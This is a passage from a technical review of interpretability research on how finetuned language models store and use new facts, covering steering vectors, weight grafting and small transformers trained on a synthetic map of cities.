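A steering vector is a list of thousands of numbers, and the *logit lens* is a simple way to look for meaning in it. At the end of a forward pass, the model multiplies the last activation by its unembedding matrix, U, to get a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies that matrix directly to a vector from an earlier layer:

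scores = U**v**

The tokens with the highest scores are the ones the vector would favour if it went straight to the output.

Wang and colleagues applied this to the vector extracted from layer 22 of a model that had learned to play safe. Two of the top ten tokens were "cautious" and "cautions". Another six meant "less", "lowering" or "reduction" in several languages, which suggests that the vector represents a meaning and not just a preference for one English word. The last two were "clarinet" and a Hindi word for "if" or "when".

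The list is suggestive, but its scores are little help in interpreting it. They ranged from 0.08 down to 0.07, while the top tokens for the Tokyo vector included fragments such as "teger" and "arrer", which scored 0.06 to 0.07. The apparent meaning therefore depends on a person's judgement of the words. The researchers judged the words by hand for layers 20 to 29 and found that the share of relevant words fell roughly in step with the vectors' effectiveness. Vectors trained from scratch were harder to interpret than extracted ones.

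The Tokyo vector's lack of readable words is weak evidence against concept reuse, because the logit lens measures only a vector's direct push towards the next token, and the token after a code name is rarely "Tokyo". A vector at that position in layer 15 has to affect the answer through later layers, which carry information from the code name to the end of the question. The safety vector acts right before the answer, where directly favouring a word like "cautious" is useful.

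### Different vectors with the same effect

Subtracting the average activation for "City 12345" from the average activation for "London" gives a simple vector that, when added in early layers, also let the model answer the test questions well. But gradient descent learned vectors that don't resemble this one, and five training runs on the same function gave five quite different vectors.

Both mismatches could be explained by unused activation entries, like the third coordinate in the toy map. The training set-up makes this more plausible, because each run began from a random vector of length one and used no weight decay, a common method that gradually shrinks unneeded weights. Nothing in the loss would have removed a harmless random component.

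Suppose two learned vectors are **u** + **n**₁ and **u** + **n**₂, where **u** is the useful part and the others are unrelated clutter of equal length |**n**|. If all three are at right angles, the cosine similarity of the two vectors is

|**u**|² / (|**u**|² + |**n**|²)

Two vectors can have exactly the same effect on the model even if their cosine similarity is only 0.1. This happens when they share the same useful component but each also has a component three times as long that has no effect, and these extra components are orthogonal to each other and to the useful one. If the learned vectors are much longer than 1, the starting vector can't account for all of the extra component, but noise during training could add to it.

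Vectors that point in different directions can also have similar effects outside out-of-context reasoning. Braun (2025) built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. The vectors pointed in distinct directions but worked about equally well, and they tended to succeed or fail on the same behaviours. The mismatch in Gemma is therefore not a problem specific to this explanation of out-of-context reasoning.

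Different training runs may produce vectors that lead to the same answers through different mechanisms, with no single concept behind them. Comparing the vectors where they are added to the model can't rule this out. If they all evoke one concept, the activations they produce should become more alike in later layers, at least in the components that affect the answer.

### One direction for self-description

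Bozoukov and colleagues restricted finetuning even further in their experiments on self-description. They used rank-1 LoRA on one MLP matrix in one layer, then replaced it with a single vector. They worked with two sizes of Gemma 2 for gambling and the secret-word game, and with Qwen 2.5 Coder for insecure code. The scores are the share of answers that correctly describe the learned behaviour:

| | Gambling | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
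|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA on every layer | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 LoRA on one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted from rank-1 LoRA | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained from scratch | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

A rank-1 correction always moves its output along one line, so finding a single direction in it is expected. A fixed shift along that line works nearly as well, which is more informative. The best vectors still fall slightly short of all-layer LoRA on the secret words, and the researchers suggest that this task is more complex. But they don't give error bars, so gaps of 0.06 or 0.07 may be noise.

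Their case that self-awareness has no common representation is weaker. They trained the same model separately on gambling and insecure code, and the cosine similarities between the resulting vectors ranged from −0.27 to 0.19. But in the Gemma functions experiments, two runs on the same task can also give very different vectors. Without a comparison between two gambling runs, the low similarity between gambling and code is little evidence that they have separate representations.

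They also removed the part of each gambling vector that pointed along a code vector, and self-description stayed at 92% or higher. This result was almost certain, because the removal leaves 96% of the vector's length even at a cosine similarity of −0.27. The failed transfers between the two tasks are better evidence.

### Training only the vectors of new tokens

Training only the vectors of new tokens resembles the code-name case in Gemma, except that the change comes before all the model's circuits. *Out-of-Context Relational Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier version of their paper on this method. In it, they used two Llama models and a Mistral model and started each new token from a random vector of typical length.

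The training data were yes-or-no questions about order, equality or subsets. For order, the model learned that each of ten tokens was smaller than the next. The test questions covered pairs farther apart, reversed pairs and comparisons of a token with itself.

The models mostly failed when given only the facts strictly needed. Llama 3 8B scored at least 97% on the pairs farther apart but only 1% on reversed pairs, because it judged nearly every statement true. It had seen only true statements in training. Adding examples of the properties not being tested raised average accuracy across all the relations to between 60% and 65%, depending on the model, which is above the 49% baseline but far from reliable.

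The models also did better when the two tokens were farther apart in the order. If a model chained a < b, b < c and so on at question time, distant pairs should be harder because they need longer chains. Shaki and colleagues propose that the learned vectors place the tokens on something like a number line, which makes distant tokens easier to compare even if their positions are noisy. They conclude in the published abstract that the core reasoning takes place during training.

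However, the accuracy figures also fit a simpler explanation. In training, the first token is always the smaller one and the last token always the larger, so a model could learn just those two facts and guess about the rest. It would still be more accurate on tokens further apart, because those pairs are more likely to include the first or last token. The two tokens furthest apart are the first and last, and both pairs eight steps apart include one of them, but only two of the eight pairs two steps apart do. The table compares Llama 3 8B with two simple calculations. One assumes noisy positions on a line, with the noise set to match the result at two steps. The other assumes 90% accuracy on pairs that include the first or last token and 50% on all others.

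| Steps apart | Llama 3 8B | Noisy line | End tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The second calculation fits better, so the rise with distance is poor evidence that the vectors encode the whole order. Some other evidence suggests that they do. When the researchers averaged the vectors from ten runs and plotted them in two dimensions, the tokens lay in order along a curve, much as the numbers 0 to 99 do in the same model, though no single run showed this pattern. Under either explanation, the model doesn't have to work through a chain of stored statements when it answers, which counts against recombination at question time.

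Different runs in Gemma may have produced such different vectors because each vector combines a shared useful part with its own clutter. Averaging ten such vectors would keep the useful part and shrink the clutter to about a third of its length (1/√10), whereas we would expect averaging ten unrelated solutions to ruin the result. The averaged token vectors performed about as well as the individual ones, with a mean change of +0.01 for Llama and −0.02 for Mistral. This supports the clutter explanation only indirectly, because the tasks and models differ from those in the Gemma experiments.

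### Does restricted training create the simple mechanism?

A method that trains only one vector can find only a steering vector. But the weights are frozen, so training can't build new circuits. The vectors' success therefore shows that the pretrained Gemma could already turn one added vector into correct distances from Tokyo and correct answers about the city. Concept reuse and store-and-extract both need such circuits.

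Replacing finetuning with one added vector doesn't show that unrestricted finetuning uses such vectors. Single-layer LoRA provides better evidence, because its update could have used 64 directions but used only one. Low-rank association predicts this result, but a single latent fact may also need only one direction. The researchers had also confined the change to one matrix in one layer, which ruled out a solution spread across the network.

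When Wang and colleagues removed that restriction, the model learned the places and functions in a way that didn't generalise. They suspect the larger finetune overfitted, learning details of the training examples instead of the rule behind them. If so, the simple solution existed, but gradient descent found another that lowered the training loss. Their abstract describes LoRA finetuning as essentially adding a constant steering vector, but for these two tasks that can be true only of the restricted version.

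The original GPT-3.5 finetunes did generalise. OpenAI's undisclosed finetuning method may restrict how the model changes, or the original data may have made memorisation harder, since five cities with thousands of distances leave more to memorise than one city. The all-layer finetune in Gemma might also have generalised with a lower learning rate or earlier stopping. Outside researchers can't inspect the GPT-3.5 weights to find out which mechanism those models learned.

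The risk task comes closest to filling the gap, since all-layer LoRA generalised there too. But the direction measurements cover only single-layer finetunes, so they don't establish that the all-layer version also amounts to adding one vector. It seems likely that restricted training selects a mechanism that pretraining made available, rather than creating one. Extending that claim to ordinary finetuning would require taking an unrestricted finetune that can name its hidden city, replacing the finetuning with a single vector, and getting the same answers.

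### When steering vectors fail

Research on steering in general suggests that a single added vector will not always work. Braun studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, using vectors built from differences between activations on contrasting examples. The vectors were more reliable when those differences pointed in similar directions and when the two kinds of example were well separated along the resulting vector. He concludes that a single direction is too simple for some behaviours. A vector that helps on average can still have no effect on some prompts, or the opposite of the intended effect on others, so an average score for questions about Tokyo may hide questions that the model never answers correctly with the vector added.

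*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts individual steering failures into four types. In the most common type, which made up 30 to 90% of failures depending on the model family, the prompt's activation pointed away from the steering direction. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model doesn't encode the concept for that prompt. Another 10 to 27% of failures occurred where small changes to the activations had large, erratic effects on later layers, and steering hardly worked there. The groups were not sharply separated, so the sorting is only approximate, but it suggests two possible reasons why the Tokyo vector worked in so few layers. Outside layers 14 to 16, the model may not represent the city in a form that an added vector can affect, or later layers may disrupt the vector's effect.

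These failures also limit what a negative result can show. If no steering vector reproduces a finetune, the finetuned model may have formed a new concept, or it may equally have reused an old one that doesn't lie along a single direction. A gradient-trained vector is a somewhat stronger test than one built from contrasting examples, because training can find directions that the contrast misses. It still can't detect a mechanism that needs different vectors for different questions.

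## Moving weights and changing the order of training

Adding a vector to a pretrained model can show what the model is able to do with a new fact, but not where ordinary finetuning stores the fact. Researchers can study the location more directly by copying some of the changed weights from a finetuned model into another model. Feng and colleagues did this for facts that a training sentence states outright, such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo". They also varied the order in which a model learned facts and their consequences, to find out how it acquires circuits that can use a new fact.

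### From John Doe to Japanese

After finetuning on that sentence, a model has to complete "The people in the city John Doe is from speak". In the store-and-extract account, *informative* components hold the new fact, *upstream* components query them with an activation for John Doe, and *downstream* components convert the retrieved answer, Tokyo, into "Japanese". A component here is one attention head or MLP block at a particular layer and token.

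Finetuning changes weights throughout the model, but on this account only the changes in the informative components matter for the answer. To find these components, the researchers define a reward R, the log probability of the correct answer's first token. They start from the original model and give a single component C its finetuned weights W′ in place of its original weights W:

informative score = R[W_C ← W′_C] − R

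If this swap raises the probability of "Japanese" from 5% to 20%, the score is ln(0.20) − ln(0.05), or about 1.39. A component that only passes on what other components have retrieved should score near zero, because the change in its own weights does not raise the probability.

A downstream component should help without any change to its own weights, provided that its input already contains the new fact. The researchers therefore record the input z′ that the component receives in the finetuned model, run the component on that input with its original weights, and put the output y into the original model:

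downstream score = R[y_C ← f_C(z′_C, W_C)] − R

Here f_C is the component's computation. For the MLP block that turns Tokyo into "Japanese", z′ contains Tokyo and the original input doesn't, so the score should be high. A component counts as upstream if replacing its output with an average value does more damage when the later layers have their finetuned weights than their original ones.

Testing every component separately would take too long, so the researchers estimated the scores from slopes. For the informative score, they multiplied the slope of R with respect to a component's weights by the change in those weights. This estimate is accurate for small changes, but it can miss components that matter only in combination. The scores are therefore better for choosing which components to investigate than for proving what a component does.

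### Different layers support different questions

The main experiments used OLMo-7b, an open model with 32 layers, and paired 20 invented names with 20 real cities. In one task, which we call the language task, the model learned where each person lives and then had to name the language of that person's city. In the other, the mayor task, it learned sentences such as "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe" and had to complete "The mayor of the city that contains Senso-ji Temple is". Both tasks require the model to chain the new fact with one from pretraining. The new fact comes first in the language task and second in the mayor task.

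The scores are consistent with the model looking up one fact and then the other. In the language task, the informative components were mostly MLP blocks in early and middle layers, at the tokens of the person's name. The downstream components were in late layers at the last token. In the mayor task, early and middle MLP blocks at the landmark's name acted as upstream components, and late MLP blocks at the last token stored the new fact. Some late attention heads also stored facts, although earlier research had mostly treated attention as a way to move information.

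To test this, Feng and colleagues finetuned the model again with some layers frozen. They measured the mean rank of the correct answer, which is the average number of wrong answers the model preferred to it. With 20 options, a perfect model scores 0 and random ordering averages 9.5. In two further tests, they finetuned every layer, then reset some layers to their original weights.

| Finetuned layers | Language task: stated fact | Language task: implication | Mayor task: stated fact | Mayor task: implication |
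|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 only | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| Last 8 only | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| All, then last 8 reset | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.30 |
| All, then first 24 reset | 5.10 | 8.40 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| None | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

A model finetuned only in its last eight layers could recite where John Doe lives but mostly couldn't name his city's language. By the time those layers retrieve Tokyo, few or no layers remain to get from the city to its language, Japanese. In the mayor task, by contrast, a fact about Tokyo's mayor stored in an early layer comes too soon to be used, because the model first has to work out that Senso-ji Temple is in Tokyo.

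A training sentence doesn't indicate which kind of question will follow, but ordinary finetuning seems to write the fact into both early and late layers, so the model can handle either kind. The reset tests support this, though they also suggest that the early and middle layers hold more of the fact. Feng and colleagues conclude that researchers who edit facts in models by hand should edit each fact at every depth.

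Storing a fact in more layers doesn't always improve generalisation. On the mayor task, the model generalised better when finetuning could change only the last eight layers (0.50, where lower is better) than when it could change all of them (1.80). Similarly, single-layer LoRA beat all-layer LoRA on the places and functions tasks in Gemma 3.

The learning rate also affects generalisation. OLMo learned the facts and generalised to their implications at 3 × 10⁻⁶, but at 1 × 10⁻⁵ it generalised much less, even though it appeared to learn the facts just as well. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B needed different learning rates from OLMo's. All three could do the language task at some setting but were worse at the mayor task. A failure to generalise after one finetune is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the necessary circuits.

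These results make the failures with two invented facts more puzzling. If finetuning writes facts at every depth, a model that has learned "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" should have a copy of each fact at the layers where it needs one. But the intermediate answer in Feng's tasks is always a real city. Pretraining has taught the model to represent Tokyo consistently, whether it reads the name or retrieves it from a landmark. When the model retrieves Hay from the first fact, the activation may not resemble the one it had for Hay when it learned the second. This could explain why forcing the two facts into layers in the right order didn't help, though neither team tested it.

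### Why the order of training matters

A model can store a fact without being able to use it. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), a model learned biographies in pretraining so well that it predicted the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy. After finetuning on questions about half of the people, it could answer almost none about the other half. Adding variety to the pretraining data improved these answers, so whether a model can use a stored fact depends on how it was trained. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) derives a related failure mathematically.

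Feng and colleagues' answer is training on the implications of facts that the model has already learned. Suppose a model has learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo and is then trained on the fact that people in his city speak Japanese. Training can make the model memorise the new fact separately, or it can improve the model's prediction by strengthening a computation that retrieves Tokyo and maps it to Japanese. If the model hasn't yet learned where he lives, it can't retrieve Tokyo, so training can't strengthen that computation.

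To test this, the researchers needed an implication that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. They gave each of the 20 cities a random animal and invented two relations, "dax" and "wug". If Tokyo's animal is the tiger, "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained OLMo on both kinds of sentence for 80 names in one of three orders: facts first, implications first, or mixed together. Every sentence appeared eight times in each order. They then trained the model on only the "dax" facts for 20 new names and tested it on their "wug" implications.

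The model learned the training sentences in all three versions. It generalised far better to the new names when it saw the facts first or saw facts and implications mixed. When it saw the implications first, it generalised only slightly.

The comparison is informative because all three versions were trained on the same sentences, repeated the same number of times. If having both kinds of sentence in the training data were enough for a model to find the rule, the order shouldn't matter. All three versions fitted the sentences, so we can't tell from a low loss on them which models had learned the rule.

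A toy calculation shows how gradient descent could produce this effect. Let *a* be the strength with which a name activates its city, *b* the strength of the link from that city to its animal, and *m* the strength of a direct, memorised link from the name to the animal. The model's score for the correct animal is

s = m + ab

The slope of *s* is 1 with respect to *m*, *a* with respect to *b*, and *b* with respect to *a*. With 80 names and 20 cities, four names share each city on average. Suppose *m* and *b* start at zero, and training on one implication raises each by 0.1 times the corresponding slope.

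If the model already knows the facts, *a* is 1. Training once on each of the four Tokyo names raises each name's own *m* by 0.1, but raises the shared *b* four times, to 0.4. When the model later learns "dax Tokyo" about a new person, that person's *a* becomes 1 and the tiger scores 0.4, although no training sentence linked the person with a tiger.

If the implications come first, *a* is 0, so the loss has zero slope with respect to *b*, and *b* doesn't change. Only the memorised links grow. Later training on the facts raises *a* to 1, but the loss on those sentences doesn't involve animals, so *b* stays at 0 and so does the new person's score for the tiger. In the mixed version, *a* grows as the model learns the facts, which lets *b* grow too.

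The toy model predicts no generalisation when training starts with implications, so it can't explain the small amount that remained. It also can't explain some results from Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Training on facts first led to more generalisation at some settings, but at others both orders led to clear and about equal generalisation. The order effect is good evidence that the toy model describes one way models learn extraction, but not that it is the only way.

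The experiment also has a confound. In both successful versions, the model was trained on implications until the end. In the unsuccessful version, the second half of training contained only facts, so the model might have built the link from cities to animals and then lost it. The model could still produce the trained implications, which makes this less likely, but memorised links may survive even if a shared link is lost.

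### Grafting the change learned from implications

*Weight grafting* avoids this confound. If a model learns the facts first and the implications second, the second stage should build the link from cities to animals. The weight change from that stage should then work in a model that knows different facts. Feng and colleagues carried out the test in four steps:

1. They trained a model on the original "dax" facts, giving weights W_F.
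2. They continued training it on the matching "wug" implications, giving W_F,I.
3. They trained another copy of OLMo on counterfactual facts, which assigned the same 80 names to different cities, giving W_F′.
4. They added the change from step 2 to the copy:

W_graft = W_F′ + (W_F,I − W_F)

For example, the original data may pair John Doe with Tokyo and the tiger, while the counterfactual data pairs him with Paris, whose animal is the lion. After the graft, a memorised link from his name to the tiger would still produce "tiger", whereas a link from cities to animals would produce "lion", even though no training sentence for either model pairs John Doe with a lion.

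In the main experiment, the graft improved the mean rank of the counterfactual animal from 9.13 to 1.13. As a control, the researchers trained a model on the same implications without first teaching it the facts, then grafted that change. The counterfactual animal's rank improved only to 8.38, while the original animal's reached 0.43. So the model that was taught the facts first learned a transferable rule from the implications, while the control model mostly memorised pairs.

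The control also addresses the concern about forgetting, because both weight changes come from training on implications, with no later stage that could have erased a shared link. The changes differ in what the model knew before that training, as the hypothesis requires.

Even the successful graft carried some memorisation, since the original animal had a mean rank of 3.30, much better than chance. The toy model predicts this mixture. After the graft, the link through Paris gives John Doe a score of 0.4 for the lion, and the memorised link gives him a score of 0.1 for the tiger.

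In the other models, memorisation was stronger. The table gives averages over five random seeds. It uses whichever of 16 combinations of learning rate and training length gave the best rank for the counterfactual animal, which biases the results in the graft's favour.

| Model | Counterfactual animal, no graft | Counterfactual animal, graft | Original animal, graft | Counterfactual animal, control |
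|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7b | 9.5 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 8.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 9.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.3 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 9.3 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 11 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 9.2 |

The graft outperformed the control in all four models, but it favoured the counterfactual animal over the original one only in OLMo. The other three models seem to have learned both the rule and the pairs, but the pairs had the stronger influence. Feng and colleagues don't know why these models generalise less well.

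They also checked whether the graft changed the same components that act downstream when the model learns new facts. The two sets of scores had a weak positive correlation (r² = 0.10 for MLP blocks and 0.07 for attention heads). The graft therefore contains something that maps cities to animals, but the scores only roughly locate it.

All of this training was done on models that had already finished most or all of pretraining. Feng and colleagues use the training to simulate what would have happened if the pretraining text had contained "dax" and "wug". But a model that can already map Tokyo to Japanese may learn much more easily to map Tokyo to a tiger. The experiments show how a model can extend its ability to use new facts, but they are less direct evidence about how it first acquired that ability.

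### Enriching a name or recalling the fact later

Whole-model grafts can't show which part of a prompt the changed weights act on. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, changed the weights during the forward pass, from one token to the next. For component *c* at token *t*, they used

weights = finetuned weights if γ_c(t) = 1, and pretrained weights if γ_c(t) = 0

where γ is a switch that the experimenter sets. The model can process "Brad Pitt" with finetuned weights, for example, and the rest of the sentence with pretrained ones. The more common method, *activation patching*, replaces an activation with one from another run and so erases whatever the model had already computed there. Switching the weights preserves that information and changes only what the model does with it.

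The researchers finetuned four models with between one and three billion parameters on about 10,000 sentences about invented films, each starring a pair of actors. They then gave the models prompts such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". The finetuned weights could help at two points:

- **Enrichment**: while the model processes "Brad Pitt", the finetuned weights add the co-star's identity to the activations for his name, and pretrained weights can carry it to the answer.
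- **Recall**: the activations for "Brad Pitt" contain nothing new, but the finetuned weights retrieve the co-star at the last token of the prompt.

The models performed almost as well as with full finetuning when they used finetuned weights only at the actor's name and the last token. Accuracy was close to zero when they used finetuned weights everywhere except those tokens. Using finetuned weights at just one of the two places was sometimes enough, depending on the model and the wording. Recall was much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in the older GPT-2 XL and Pythia.

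In these results, the model succeeds if the correct name is among its five most probable next tokens, which can make a pathway look better than it is. In one example with recall alone, Gemma gave "John" a probability of 90% and the correct "Uta" 0.8%, which counted as a success because "Uta" came fifth. The researchers chose this measure because a grafted model often falls back on common words or names even when it has retrieved some of the right information. Stricter and looser cut-offs gave the same overall pattern, but each pathway on its own looked weaker with a strict cut-off.

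Nief and colleagues also tested which components perform the recall. They used the reversal curse to train a model on the task without the answers. This model saw each pair of actors in only one order, so it learned how such sentences work but couldn't answer questions in the other order. A second model saw both orders. They then moved weights from the second model into the first at the last token. In Gemma and Llama, moving the MLP blocks and the matrices that write attention's output into the activations recovered most of the performance, even when they moved only those in the last quarter of the layers. Leaving out the attention output matrices lowered accuracy by 29% in Gemma. The rest of the attention mechanism had to suit the task, but didn't need to have learned the particular fact.

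The pattern was similar when the actors were invented and when the training data gave real films the wrong casts. It also appeared, more weakly, in a Gemma model finetuned on 20 Wikipedia articles about recent films and five rewordings of each. The split between enrichment and recall therefore does not come only from the templates, although all these tests concern films.

Enrichment and recall correspond roughly to the early and late copies of a fact that Feng and colleagues found. Either copy can be enough to answer a direct question about a co-star. For a question about the co-star's country, recall in the last layers would probably come too late, as it did for John Doe's language. Nief and colleagues tested only direct questions, so it is not yet clear whether a model can recall a fact at the last token and still reason from it.

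### Extending the method to inferred facts

These experiments explain how a model uses a fact stated in its training data, but not how it infers one from scattered evidence. City 50337 poses the opposite problem to the one in the order experiment, because the model is trained on thousands of distances that follow from the city being Paris but never on the fact that it is Paris.

The toy calculation suggests how the two could be related. In Feng's order experiment, the model knew each person's city (*a*) and had to learn the link from cities to animals (*b*). For City 50337, pretraining has supplied some link from Paris to its distances (*b*), but the model doesn't know that the code name means Paris (*a*). The slope with respect to *a* is *b*, which pretraining has already raised above zero. Training on the distances can therefore strengthen the code name's association with Paris, and hundreds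 of distances all strengthen that same association. The circuits that normally turn a stored fact into an answer would then determine which fact finetuning stores.

Feng's set-up could test this with few changes. Once a model has learned the link from cities to animals, researchers could teach it only that Jane Doe "wug the tiger" and test whether it completes "Jane Doe dax" with "Tokyo". To make the task inductive, they could give every city several invented properties and share each property among several cities, so that identifying Jane Doe's city would require combining several sentences. A control model trained on the same sentences about Jane Doe, but not on the links from cities to properties, should fail.

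Grafting by token could also be applied to an open model that has inferred a hidden city. If finetuning has tied "City 50337" to Paris, the model should be able to answer questions about the city's country and food with finetuned weights at the code name alone and pretrained weights everywhere else. The steering vectors for Tokyo showed only that a change at the code name can be enough, whereas a graft would test where the finetune itself put the information. Success wouldn't completely rule out recombination at question time, because the added information could still be a set of distances to other cities. Comparing the resulting activation with the model's usual activation for Paris would help to distinguish the two explanations.

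## Training small transformers on an invented world

Researchers outside OpenAI can't list the texts from which GPT-3.5 learned about Paris, so they can't say exactly what finetuning had to add. They can avoid this problem by inventing a small world, generating all the training text from it and training a transformer from scratch. They then know every hidden fact and everything the model has seen. They can also repeat pretraining with one thing changed, which would be far too expensive with a large model.

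Park's world consists of 5,075 real cities, each with more than 100,000 people, on a flat map. The hidden facts are their coordinates. Every city has a random number as its name, so the name gives no hint of the location, and the model never sees a coordinate. It sees only lines such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769", which it reads one character at a time. Seven tasks generate these lines, with a million examples each:

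| Task | What the model has to predict |
|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart two cities are |
| Triangle area | The area of the triangle between three cities |
| Angle | The angle that three cities form |
| Compass | Which of eight directions leads from one city to another |
| Inside | Whether a city lies within the area enclosed by several others |
| Perimeter | The length of the outline around several cities |
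| Crossing | Whether the lines joining two pairs of cities cross |

The transformer has six layers, and its activations have 128 entries.

### The map in the activations

Park first trained a separate model on each task. A linear probe could recover the cities' coordinates almost perfectly from every model except the one for crossing, which failed to learn its task. But the activations had very different shapes. Distance models arranged the cities in thin threads, angle models spread them over a sheet, and compass models grouped them in clusters. Models did learn crossing when Park trained them on it together with any other task, perhaps because training on the other task produced a map that the model could use for crossing.

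Park plotted the activations of a model trained on all seven tasks, using the directions in which they varied most as axes. The plot showed a recognisable map of the world, even without a probe.

Researchers have also missed a map that was there. An earlier team trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan and concluded that the models were far from recovering the street map. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports a highly faithful map inside one of these models, which was trained on random walks, and shows by changing the model's activations that it uses the map to navigate. Park's probes of the city models don't include this kind of test.

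### Comparing two maps with centred kernel alignment

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares the similarities between cities in one model's activations with those in another's. It can therefore detect a shared map even when one model stores longitude in a single entry of its activations and the other spreads it over fifty, which an entry-by-entry comparison would miss.

Let X be a table of one model's activations, with a row for each city, and Y the same table for another model. After subtracting each column's average, we compute K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The entry K_ij is the dot product of the activations for cities i and j, which is large if the first model places them in the same direction from the centre. The similarity of the two models is

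CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / (√(Σ K_ij²) · √(Σ L_ij²))

where each sum covers all pairs of cities. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and rotating or enlarging a whole map doesn't change it.

If one model places three cities at −1, 0 and 1 along a line, and a second places them at 10, 20 and 30 along another line, the two models have a CKA of 1. A third model that swaps the last two cities, placing the three at −1, 1 and 0, has a CKA of 0.25 with the first. With thousands of cities, a high score is unlikely to arise by chance. If a model gave each of 4,500 cities a random vector of 256 numbers, the length Park used, its CKA with a true map would be about 0.005.

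Excluding the crossing task, representational similarity (CKA) between models trained on single tasks was as low as 0.48, and distance models resembled the others least. CKA was always above 0.84 between models trained on two tasks. Even when these models had no task in common, it averaged about 0.85 in the later layers. Park takes this as partial support for the idea that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one.

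Convergence may be easier in this world than in most, because two numbers per city determine every answer. Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, trained transformers on properties of permutations, such as how many items stay in their original place. Models that had each learned four different properties had average CKAs of only 0.27 to 0.36. CKA did not consistently increase when more of the properties were mathematically related. The training and measurements differ from Park's, but a permutation also has many more features that a model could represent or ignore.

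### Adding Atlantis

Park then added Atlantis, a group of 100 invented cities in the middle of the Atlantic, and finetuned the seven-task model on it one task at a time, using 100,000 examples involving Atlantis for each task. To limit forgetting, Park mixed in 20,000 of the original examples, plus 256 from every task, none mentioning Atlantis, to preserve the model's ability to do each one.

He tested each finetuned model on Atlantis questions from all seven tasks, which gives a table with a row for each task trained and a column for each task tested. For tasks with numerical answers, the score is

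improvement = log(E₀ / E) / log(E₀ / E_old)

where E₀ is the error on Atlantis before finetuning, E is the error afterwards and E_old is the pretrained model's error on ordinary cities. If these are 1,000, 100 and 10, the score is 0.5. A model that handles Atlantis as well as any other place scores 1.

Training on angles raised the scores on every task, while training on distances raised only the distance score. The more that training on a task helped the model with other tasks about Atlantis, the less that task tended to benefit from training on the others, though this pattern was noisy.

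The Atlantis cities are close together, with a standard deviation of three degrees in each coordinate, so a model could improve a lot by learning only that certain numbers belong to places in the mid-Atlantic. This may explain part of the success with angles. It also makes the failure with distances more striking, because even that rough location did not carry over to the other tasks.

The CKA values from the single-task models partly predicted which tasks would transfer to which. This is puzzling because the model that Park finetuned was a separate one that had learned all seven tasks together. Whatever makes the distance task different seems to persist through joint pretraining, even though the jointly trained model appears to have one map for all seven tasks.

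### Distances interfere with other tasks

Combining two tasks should do no harm, because all the Atlantis examples describe the same consistent world. Park's simple expectation was that a model finetuned on two tasks would do as well on each test as the better of the two models finetuned on one:

expected improvement = max(improvement from task 1, improvement from task 2)

He tried all 21 pairs. The models that fell clearly below this expectation had all trained on distances. So adding correct information about Atlantis could leave a model less able to use Atlantis elsewhere.

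The activations changed in the same way. Park fitted a linear probe to 4,000 ordinary cities and used it to read the locations of the new Atlantis cities. After training on angles and compass directions, the new cities appeared close to their true positions. After training on distances and perimeters, the probe failed completely, and the new cities' activations lay off the surface formed by those of the old ones. Across all pairs of tasks, location errors were nearly ten times larger when one of the tasks was distance.

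In one control, a model that had Atlantis in its pretraining data placed the new cities as accurately as the others, so their location is not inherently difficult to learn. In another, a model with about four times as many parameters showed the same interference, so lack of capacity is probably not the cause either.

Park calls tasks with low CKA "divergent" and suggests that they may harm finetuning in general. However, distance is the only clear example among his seven tasks, and it could be unusual for some other reason. He describes the evidence as correlational and doesn't claim that raising a task's CKA would improve its transfer. Models trained on perimeters, which are sums of distances, often formed a sheet much like the ones formed by models trained on angles, so the problem isn't simply that distances are the wrong kind of information.

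### How finetuning can miss a shared map

Park proposes that finetuning on distances stores the new cities in "hidden spaces", parts of the activations that the distance task uses and the other tasks mostly don't. A small calculation shows how this could happen in a model that handles all its old cities correctly.

Suppose pretraining has left two copies of each city's position *z*, one in a shared component *s* and one in a private component *p*. All the other tasks read *s*. The distance task reads a mixture:

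position used for distances = 0.25*s* + 0.75*p*

For every old city, *s* = *p* = *z*, so all the tasks use the same location. A new city starts with both components at zero. Training on distances moves *p* three times as fast as *s*, because the distance task depends on it three times as strongly. Training stops when the mixture equals *z*, at *s* = 0.4*z* and *p* = 1.2*z*. The model now gets the distances exactly right, but in every other task it places the city only 40% of the way from the centre of the map to its true location.

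High CKA would not rule out such a private component. If two models share a two-dimensional map and one also has a private component with 30% of the map's spread, their CKA is still 0.998. CKA mostly reflects the largest differences between cities, and gradient descent may act on much smaller ones.

The calculation doesn't explain the interference, because if the training data also includes angles, they should pull *s* to the right place whatever the distances do. Real finetuning changes all the weights, so training on distances may also disturb the circuits that the other tasks use, but Park did not trace how this would happen.

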